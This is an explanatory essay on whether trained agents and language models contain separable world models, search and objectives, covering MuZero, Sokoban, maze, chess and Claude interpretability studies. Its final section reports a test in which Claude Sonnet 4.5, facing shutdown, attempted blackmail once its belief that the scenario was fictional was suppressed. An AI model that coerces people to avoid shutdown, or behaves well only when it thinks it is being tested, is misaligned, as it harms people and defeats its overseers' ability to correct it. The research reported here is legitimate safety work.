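A hand-written program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these networks to plan. Starting from the current hidden state, it explores possible futures one line of play at a time, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At each point, it follows the action a with the highest

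Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the current estimate of the action's value, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy favours and the search has seldom tried. If it has tried two actions equally often, and f gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02, the bonus for the first is 30 times as large. At the end of a line, the search uses f's value estimate instead of playing on. MuZero then chooses a real action according to how often the search tried each one.

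During training, the program runs the model five steps ahead along a recorded game and adds up the errors in its predicted rewards, values and policy. It compares the rewards with the real ones, the values with the game's later results, and the policy with the share of tries that the search gave each action. For Atari, the value targets also include the search's estimates. The program uses the total error to adjust all three networks together. No term compares the hidden state with the true state of the game, and Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state can represent anything that helps with the predictions. *Proper Value Equivalence* interprets a variant of this loss as training for value equivalence, the standard under which a model may confuse pears with bare squares.

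Schrittwieser and colleagues argue for joining the parts because, if representation, model and planner develop separately, the agent can't adapt its representation or model to planning, and errors in the model may compound over several steps. Earlier agents that modelled every pixel also used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the game.

### Where the objective, model and search end up

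MuZero has no module like U. Instead, g encodes the game's score as a predicted reward, f as a predicted value, and p as a tendency to choose actions that led to high scores. If an engineer replaced the reward output of g, the search would still rely on values and a policy learned for the old reward. The hidden state might also lack information that the new objective requires.

The search is easier to find, since programmers wrote it, and easy to switch off. Switching it off doesn't remove all the benefit of planning, because the policy in f learns to reproduce the search's choices. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it selected actions from this policy alone, and more simulations improved the scores only slightly, up to about 100 per action. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy has internalised the benefits of search. This may mean that f has stored good responses without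 learning to search. Either way, the agent still pursues the old objective after an engineer disables the tree search.

Planning helped much more in Go. MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it still matched a program that had the exact rules when both searched for ten seconds per move. This shows that g and the tree search work well together when f guides the search, but it doesn't show that g is accurate for moves f would never suggest.

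### A model that works only with its own policy

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model on such actions. They trained 30 MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task, 30 on a spacecraft landing task called Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted with the sum from the real environment.

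The predictions were nearly perfect one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even for the policy that had collected the training data. When He and colleagues ranked all possible short action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. Models from early in training were also inaccurate when evaluating the better policies that the same agents developed later, most clearly in pole balancing and Lunar Lander. If a model doesn't rate a good policy highly, it can't help the search find that policy, however long the search runs.

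They tested how useful the model was without its policy by replacing p with equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced f's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that only the model could contribute knowledge of the task. This search worked to some extent in pole balancing, though far less well than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

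With the learned policy restored, planning did better than the policy alone in pole balancing and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The policy speeds up the search and keeps it near actions for which the model is accurate. He and colleagues measured this second effect in pole balancing, where simulated action sequences had smaller errors when the search used the learned policy than when it gave every action equal probability.

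On the grid of apples and pears, the equivalent would be an M that is wrong about pears and an S that never proposes stepping onto one. The two modules perform well when an engineer tests them together, because each fault hides the other, but a new S that explores freely runs into M's errors. Moving the model to another planner caused the failures in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although a separable world model should allow that change.

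The study covers three environments, two of them simple, and He and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to agents with additional training goals, such as reconstructing observations, which they expect might help a model generalise when there is little data. They also cite a study by Hamrick and colleagues, which found that planning helped mainly by producing better data and targets during training, and that planning after training added little in most domains. If that holds generally, much of what the search contributes to a finished MuZero agent is already in f.

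### Goals given as pictures

Two recent systems, LeWM and DINO-WM, keep the objective out of the world model's training, which needs no reward. Yann LeCun, whose six-module design separates the world model from the cost function, is a co-author of both. In each system, an encoder turns an image into a hidden state, and a predictor computes the next hidden state from recent states and actions (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026, *DWM*). LeWM trains its encoder from scratch, while DINO-WM uses an existing image network with fixed parameters.

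The goal is a picture of the desired situation, and the encoder turns this picture into a hidden state too. A separate planner draws several hundred random action sequences and uses the predictor to find out where each one leads. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal state, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to them and repeats. The agent then carries out the start of the resulting plan. The user can change the objective by supplying another picture.

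This is close to the three-way split, and an engineer could replace the planner or the goal without retraining the predictor. But part of the objective depends on the world model, because the encoder determines which situations count as close to the goal. If it gives apples and pears almost the same hidden state, a picture of a pear will also send the agent to apples. For a task in which a cup has to catch a ball on a string, Zhang and colleagues replaced the distance with a small network trained to recognise success. They trained a separate version for each world model, using that model's predictions, so the scoring module also depended on the world model.

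### A module that should ignore actions

Zhang and colleagues wanted to divide the predictor's work further, into the world effect, which is the change that would occur if the agent did nothing, and the action effect, which is the rest. When an agent pushes a block on a slope, for example, gravity causes part of the movement and the push causes the rest. In a version of a block-pushing task where gravity keeps the block sliding, LeWM's planning success fell to 32%, from 94% on a level table. Success was still only 30% after examples without any action were added to the training data.

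The DWM method adds a module called the world head during training. Let ẑ be the predicted next hidden state and ẑʷ the world head's output. DWM defines the action part as the remainder, ẑ − ẑʷ. For each example, the program keeps the history and substitutes an action from another example. One loss term trains the world head to give similar outputs for the two actions and different outputs for different histories. Another pushes ẑʷ and the action part towards being perpendicular, so that they don't carry the same information.

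To check the result, Zhang and colleagues kept the history fixed, tried several random actions and measured how much each output varied.

| Task | Variance of the full prediction | Variance of the world head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a sliding block | 0.864 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| Moving between rooms with a constant drift | 0.0847 | 0.000376 | 0.0045 |
| Moving a jointed arm against gravity | 0.0072 | 0.00008 | 0.0107 |

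The world head's output barely changes with the action, as its label requires, while the full prediction still does. Training rewarded the head for this, so the test mainly confirms that training worked. It doesn't show that the head represents gravity or drift, because a head that gave each history an arbitrary code, whatever the action, would also pass. The loss also compares only directions and ignores the length of ẑʷ, so it can't train the head to predict how far the block will slide.

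A more direct test would be to run the simulator without any action and compare the real change with the world head's output. Zhang and colleagues define the world effect as the change that occurs without an action, but they do not report this comparison. They changed the direction of gravity after training and found that the action part stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means the same direction. A clean separation would produce this result, but a model that did not respond to the new gravity could also produce it.

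Planning success rose from 32% to 44% with the sliding block, from 60% to 70.7% with the arm and from 60% to 76.7% in the rooms. The average one-step prediction error for the block fell by about 90%. The extra training signal was therefore useful, whether or not the world head learned the world effect. Zhang and colleagues remove the head after training and plan with the full prediction, so the finished system has no separate module for the world effect.

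## Looking for the parts in small trained agents

MuZero has separate networks and a hand-written search, but many agents are a single network. Researchers have to find out whether any part of such a network plans, and towards what goal. They have made the most progress with small networks that solve puzzles or play board games, where they know the rules exactly and can compare a supposed plan with the moves the agent then makes.

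### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a model of the environment. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost 1 for each box it pushed off a target and 0.1 for every step. Earlier studies had suggested that networks of this type plan. For example, they solved more levels when researchers gave them extra time by showing them the opening position ten times.

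The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the level. The network updates the channels with kernels, small tables of weights that determine how the new number on a square depends on the earlier numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the grid, so whatever the network has learned about pushing a box to the right applies on every square.

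Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and could read the network's plans directly from many of them. For example, in a channel for pushing boxes to the right, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. To test their labels for the channels, they changed the activations in ways that should make the agent take a different action of their choice. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which this worked.

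| Channels | What a high number on a square means | Number | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | The agent will walk from here in the channel's direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 | not reported |
| Next action, on the grid | The agent is here and will move in the channel's direction next | 4 | 98.9% |
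| Next action, pooled | The same, but on every square at once | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entity | There is a target here, or in some channels a box or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| Unlabelled | No clear pattern | 21 | not reported |

The agent-movement channels scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. Interventions based on probes from earlier studies succeeded in 82.5% of cases for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

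The 59 path channels are the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference is only partly due to the number of channels, since clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan. But some of the planning may happen elsewhere, given the 10.5% drop and the 21 channels that remain unlabelled.

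### How the network builds a plan

In a simplified example, a box stands on the second square of a row and the target is the eighth. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares two to seven. Kernels that respond to the picture of the level mark the box's square and the square just before the target in a "push right" channel. Plan extension kernels then copy these marks to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. After one round, the marks cover squares two, three, six and seven, and after a second they cover all six squares, which completes the plan. Other kernels handle turns by passing a mark to a channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so the planned path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

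Negative numbers at walls and targets stop the plan from growing. They also let the network abandon a path that runs into a wall. The negative number at the wall spreads back along the path through the same extension kernels and weakens it, so that another branch can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative numbers positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the neighbouring part of the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next ten or so moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative numbers in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as suppressing rival plans.

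When two plans would push the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions inhibit each other, and the channel with the higher activation wins. Only the short-term channels do this, so the network can push one box right through a square while keeping a plan to push another box down through the same square later. When Taufeeque and colleagues switched off the kernels that connect "down" and "right", two equally good plans stayed active together.

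Shorter paths usually win this contest because they connect the box to the target sooner. To check whether path length itself affects the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished plans in its memory, one for a 13-square path and one for a 7-square path, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer path, because its straight end gave it a higher activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter path.

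### Search, rules and preferences in the same weights

A planner like S on the grid of apples and pears would use a separate world model M to predict where each push leads. In the Sokoban network, the kernel that copies a "push right" mark one square to the right encodes the fact that a push moves the box one square in that direction. Copying the mark is also how the search extends the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe such kernels as part of a learned transition model. If the rules changed so that every push moved a box two squares, an engineer could not correct the world model without changing the search, because the same weights implement both.

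The current layout is easier to separate from the search. The picture of the level gives the positions of walls, boxes and targets, and the entity channels hold some of these positions. The world model, in the narrow sense of a representation of the current state, is therefore partly distinct from the search, but the rules for what follows from an action are not.

The objective has no separate module either. The target squares are part of the input picture, and the kernels that respond to them start the backward half of each plan. Since targets appear in different places in training, the search can reach many destinations, but this doesn't show that it could plan a path to anything other than a target square. The preference for short paths is even harder to locate. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for every step, so the six extra pushes on the longer path lower the total by 0.6, but the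 path channels contain no number for this penalty that an engineer could change. The network usually avoids long paths because its search takes longer to complete them.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as an example of the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described. The evidence for search is strong, since they can trace how the network extends, abandons and selects plans. The definition also requires an objective that the system explicitly represents, and the evidence for that is weaker. They compare the path activations to a value function but list important differences, including the missing step cost.

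They also used their account of the search to improve the network. The network failed on large levels because the marks faded as a path grew longer, so they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2. It could then solve zigzag levels as large as 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. With larger factors, the plans became chaotic and the network could no longer back out of wrong paths.

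Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. The account still doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the plan. All five networks have the same architecture, which suits a search that spreads from square to square, and networks with other architectures may learn something different.

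### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for an objective directly. Their 3.5-million-parameter network had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided. Using three distances, they could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walk was the same length. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation determines which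 one it pursues.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues identified by eye 11 channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the dividing point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

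Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a place of their choice by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5. To measure how well this worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would have only about a 2.6% chance of following a ten-step route without any detour. The method worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Placing cheese on a square worked better than any of these changes, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

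They describe what they found as goal representations. However, a number that marks the cheese's location could belong to the world model, as a record that there is cheese on this square, or to the objective, as an instruction to go there. Moving the marked location would have the same effect in both cases. Another of their experiments favours the first reading. They recorded the activations with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent became less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the difference did not make it seek the cheese more. We would expect these results if the difference carried information about where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the agent's objective favours reaching it.

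To settle the question, researchers would need an agent that uses the location of the cheese for more than one purpose, such as one that must fetch it in some mazes and avoid it in others. Changing the cheese's location in the world model should then change where the agent goes in the first kind of maze and which place it avoids in the second.

### Goals in an open-ended game

A maze has few candidate goals, so a researcher can tell which ones an agent might have. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget the search in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters and a billion steps of training.

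The researchers first trained linear probes to read possible goals from the agent's activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because the surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. So the activations gave a linear probe no extra information about the agent's goals. Steering the agent with what the probes had learned didn't change what it pursued.

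They had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. Then they copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, depending on the task, were enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. The modified agents made torches, built bridges over water or hunted cows.

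The researchers conclude that the agent has goal-specific reflexes, which they can partly retarget, but no long-term reasoning that they could aim at a new goal. They found separate sets of weights for separate goals and no shared location for a target. This resembles the collection of heuristics that Rohin Shah expected, but the agent is small, and the game may not reward long-term planning enough to produce anything else.

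The experiment also doesn't show where the original goals were stored. The transplanted weights came from extra training, so they show that a few changes are enough to give the agent a new aim. The researchers suspect that these changes strengthened an existing preference for hunting cows rather than adding a new one, but they call their results on this point inconclusive.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

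Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the tree search and examined the network that proposes moves. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve them.

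If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the move it will make after the opponent's reply, which Jenner and colleagues call the third move because they count both sides' turns. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the square where the third move ends reduced the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in its probability from 50% to 13% would. Copying other squares had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the square where the first move ends.

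Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head (a component that passes information between squares) that often carried information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

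The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But an optimisation procedure has to compare alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 positions with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line ends often made the network more likely to start the other line, as expected if it were comparing them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. The network used different attention heads for different patterns of squares, and some heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz can't rule out that this apparent look-ahead is sophisticated pattern matching.

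Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each would produce. In many puzzles, an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half end in checkmate. Most of the winning moves involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

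Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on these puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets and found that it would put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the mistake doesn't come from what training rewards. They suspect it comes from a habit of safe play that works well in ordinary games. When they steered the activations at layer 13 to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change may have made it less cautious in general and not just removed an obstacle to moves it had already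 found.

In these positions, one part of the network works but the rest overrides it. If an engineer retargeted only the look-ahead, the late layers would still push the agent towards quiet moves. This tendency is more like a stored reaction that competes with the search than a second objective, because the network's estimate of who will win favoured the correct move in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements it.

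### Dividing a network without a hypothesis

In all these studies, researchers had some idea of what to look for, such as a cheese location or a future move, but graph clustering can be used without one. It treats each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, and divides the points into groups so that most of the strong links are within groups. But strongly linked neurons do not necessarily belong to the same part of the three-way split into world model, optimisation procedure and objective. In the Sokoban network, the short-term channels for each direction reinforce themselves and inhibit those for other directions. A clustering method that accounts for the signs of the weights could therefore return one group for each direction, each containing a quarter of the search and a quarter of the rules of movement.

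To learn a weight mask for a task, the researcher freezes the trained weights and trains a switch for each one, so that the network can still do the task with as many weights as possible switched off. The transplants in Craftax selected weights more crudely, by how much each had changed during retraining. A mask shows which weights are enough for a task, but an agent needs its world model, search and objective for nearly every task, so a mask for fetching apples would contain all three. Comparing it with a mask for fetching pears might isolate the objective if both tasks use the same map and search. But the two masks could also differ because the network can do the same task with different sets of weights.

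Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts, even when several parts share the same neurons. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the pattern v the incoming activations contain and adds that amount of the pattern u to the output. If the activations for an input contain none of v, the term has no effect and the researcher can remove it for that input.

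A matrix can be written as such a sum in many ways, so the method favours parts that the network seldom needs. Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for an apple and (0, 1) for a pear, and passes both on unchanged. We can split its matrix into one part that passes on the first number and another that passes on the second, so the layer needs only one part for each fruit. We can also split it into one part that outputs the average of the two numbers in both places, and another that outputs half their difference, with opposite signs in the two places. These parts add up to the same matrix, but the layer needs both for each fruit, so the method favours the first split.

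*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tests which parts of a network are needed for a given input by weakening or removing random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary ones and checking whether the output stays the same. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version that searches for the combination that damages the output most. This test is stricter because a harmful combination may be too rare to turn up at random. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the newer method found parts with recognisable roles, some of them spread over several attention heads. Editing some of these parts by hand changed how the model predicts emotions in a predictable way.

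The method can therefore find parts that nobody had described in advance, but it can't identify which of them count as world model, search or objective. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and treat weights that are repeatedly needed together as candidates for a single mechanism. If an agent consults its map, plans and scores the results before every move, it needs all three functions every time, so little apart from the method's bias towards simple parts would separate them. The method might work better on an agent that fetches apples on some inputs and pears on others, because the weights specific to apples would be unused when the goal was a pear.

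## Looking for the parts in language models

Researchers studying a language model have no grid or fixed rules to check a supposed plan against. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes each position separately. Any world model, planner or objective in the model has to share this stream. Researchers know most about how models store facts.

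### Editing a fact

ROME ("rank one model editing") is a method for overwriting a single fact. To find where to edit, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a procedure called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" reduced the probability to 0.001. The procedure then copies activations from the original run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the copied activations carry the fact. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effect in the MLP blocks of early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

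ROME treats a matrix W in one of these blocks as a memory. The activation that enters it for the Space Needle is a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. To make the model answer "Paris", ROME works out a value v that would produce this answer and adds a simple matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. The most basic choice would be

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk),

which leaves the output unchanged for any key perpendicular to k. Real keys overlap, so ROME also uses statistics about other subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same kind of update to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

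These edits work in one direction only. The link from Seattle to the Space Needle is separate from the link from the Space Needle to Seattle, so changing both takes two edits. On the grid of apples and pears, moving the apple in M changes every prediction that involves it, whereas a ROME edit changes only how the model continues text about one subject.

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could state correctly, and tried the editing method ROME at nine of the model's layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raised this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or 99%. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the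 last. Yet causal tracing located many of the facts outside the range of layers that engineers normally edit.

At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used several editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

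The same thing could happen in a swap test. If an engineer installs a new objective in a module and the behaviour changes as predicted, the new objective may be overriding an old one that is still elsewhere in the network. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence about where the original content was, and no evidence that it is gone.

### Keeping facts in a separate store

Engineers can choose where a model's facts will be stored before training it, instead of searching for them afterwards. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, extracted 54.6 million facts from a Wikipedia corpus into a database. Each entry has an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, date of birth, 15 August 1769. They also inserted database queries and the returned values into the training text.

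The training error leaves out the tokens of the returned value, so the model is penalised for writing the wrong query but not for failing to know Napoleon's birthday. It therefore learns when to look something up, and it can use the returned value in the words that follow.

The researchers had their models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a trusted source supports. A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9%. The same model trained without lookups scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The versions trained with and without lookups were about equally good at general language understanding. Deleting entries from the database made a model lose the corresponding facts immediately and keep the others.

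This training discourages memorisation but doesn't rule it out. If the annotation misses a sentence that mentions Napoleon's birthday, the model can still learn the date from it. The design also deliberately leaves general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that people have mothers and birthplaces. The database therefore supplies only the particular facts in a world model, and the network still holds the regularities needed to predict what follows from an event.

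Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the store inside the model. It uses the last two or three tokens to find entries in a large table of learned parameters (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). A gate compares each entry with the current residual stream and multiplies the entry by a number between 0 and 1, so entries that don't suit the context have little effect. An ordinary transformer may need about six layers to recognise the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", whereas a table could in principle do this in one step. The rest of the network can still memorise facts, but the table makes this less necessary.

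To see what the table contributes, Cheng and colleagues switched off its output in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. They caution that the model was trained with the table, so switching it off may also disrupt computations that rely on its output, and this could account for some of the loss. The performance that remains on the factual tests suggests that the rest of the network has some factual knowledge too.

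The table helps with reasoning as well as storing facts. Compared with a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation, Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues explain that with the table, early layers don't have to recognise common phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Activations in layer 5 of their model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the comparison model. Removing the table to remove knowledge would therefore also leave fewer layers for reasoning.

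### Separating recitation from reasoning

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights of a model that has no separate store. The method uses curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 50 in its own direction and 0 in the others'. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature in each of these directions is only 0.05. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 each time, averages 1. Weights used for memorisation therefore have lower average curvature than weights used for many inputs.

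The researchers collected the activations entering each MLP matrix and the gradients on its output side, then used the main patterns in both to split the matrix into components. They ranked the components by estimated curvature and removed the flattest ones. In one layer of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the flatter half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to text the model had not memorised.

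Removing the flat components greatly reduced verbatim recitation, including of passages the researchers had not targeted. Fact recall and arithmetic also worsened. Logical reasoning and the ability to find facts in a supplied text remained intact, and reasoning sometimes improved. Merullo and colleagues suggest that fact recall and arithmetic depend on weights with narrow uses.

This division doesn't match the one between world model and planner. Arithmetic is a procedure, but it gets worse along with factual recall, while general rules about how the world works could well be in the widely used weights. The method also doesn't assign each fact to a specific location. Merullo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that memorised content is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed.

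### Words chosen in advance

Most of the evidence on planning here comes from a tool called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied to Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they measured how small changes to the residual stream h_ℓ affect the final layer, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

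J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that normally turns the final layer into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. High-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Sandmann and colleagues read the early layers of a chess network by applying only its final output step, whereas the Jacobian lens also accounts for what the layers in between usually do.

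The lens associates each token with a direction in the model's activations. Researchers can swap two concepts by exchanging how strongly the activation points in their directions and leaving the rest unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues used this to test for planning in verse. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line ending in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the intended ending to choose the words leading up to it.

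The couplet is a single example, but the researchers measured a success rate for swaps in a related task, which tests reasoning with known facts rather than a choice between possible endings. They used 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

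The verse experiment, like Jenner and colleagues' work on chess, doesn't show whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz looked for such comparisons in chess positions with two good lines of play, and researchers could do the same with couplets that have two rhymes of about equal quality. If the model compares the rhymes, suppressing one should strengthen the other before the model writes the line, and changing what counts as a good poem should change which rhyme it chooses.

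Language models also raise a problem that the chess network doesn't, because they learn to predict text written by people who plan. A model that has learned how poets work may be predicting that a poet would aim for "fight", much as M on the grid might have to predict the moves of a second fruit picker. A language model's predicted word is also its action, so the planned rhyme could belong to the world model or to the planner.

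### Preferences, traits and beliefs

Researchers have also found directions that represent emotions, characters and moral concepts. Adding such a direction to the activations, which is known as steering, can change what a model writes, but this doesn't show that the direction is an objective. An objective has to score outcomes, and a search has to use those scores to choose between them. On the grid, an engineer could steer the agent by strengthening the activation for the move "left". That activation is not an objective, because the agent would go left on any map, even if there were no apple there.

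Some of these directions describe people. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study by Sofroniew and others, in which the same directions represented an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a third person or the AI assistant. A representation of a story character's fear is part of a world model, even if strengthening that representation makes the assistant write as though it were afraid.

Changing a belief can also look like changing an objective. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an assistant with access to a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such tokens. The model now said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail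 in 13 runs. If the removal affected only the belief that the situation was invented, the objective stayed the same, but someone who saw only the change in behaviour might think the researchers had removed a direction for ethics.

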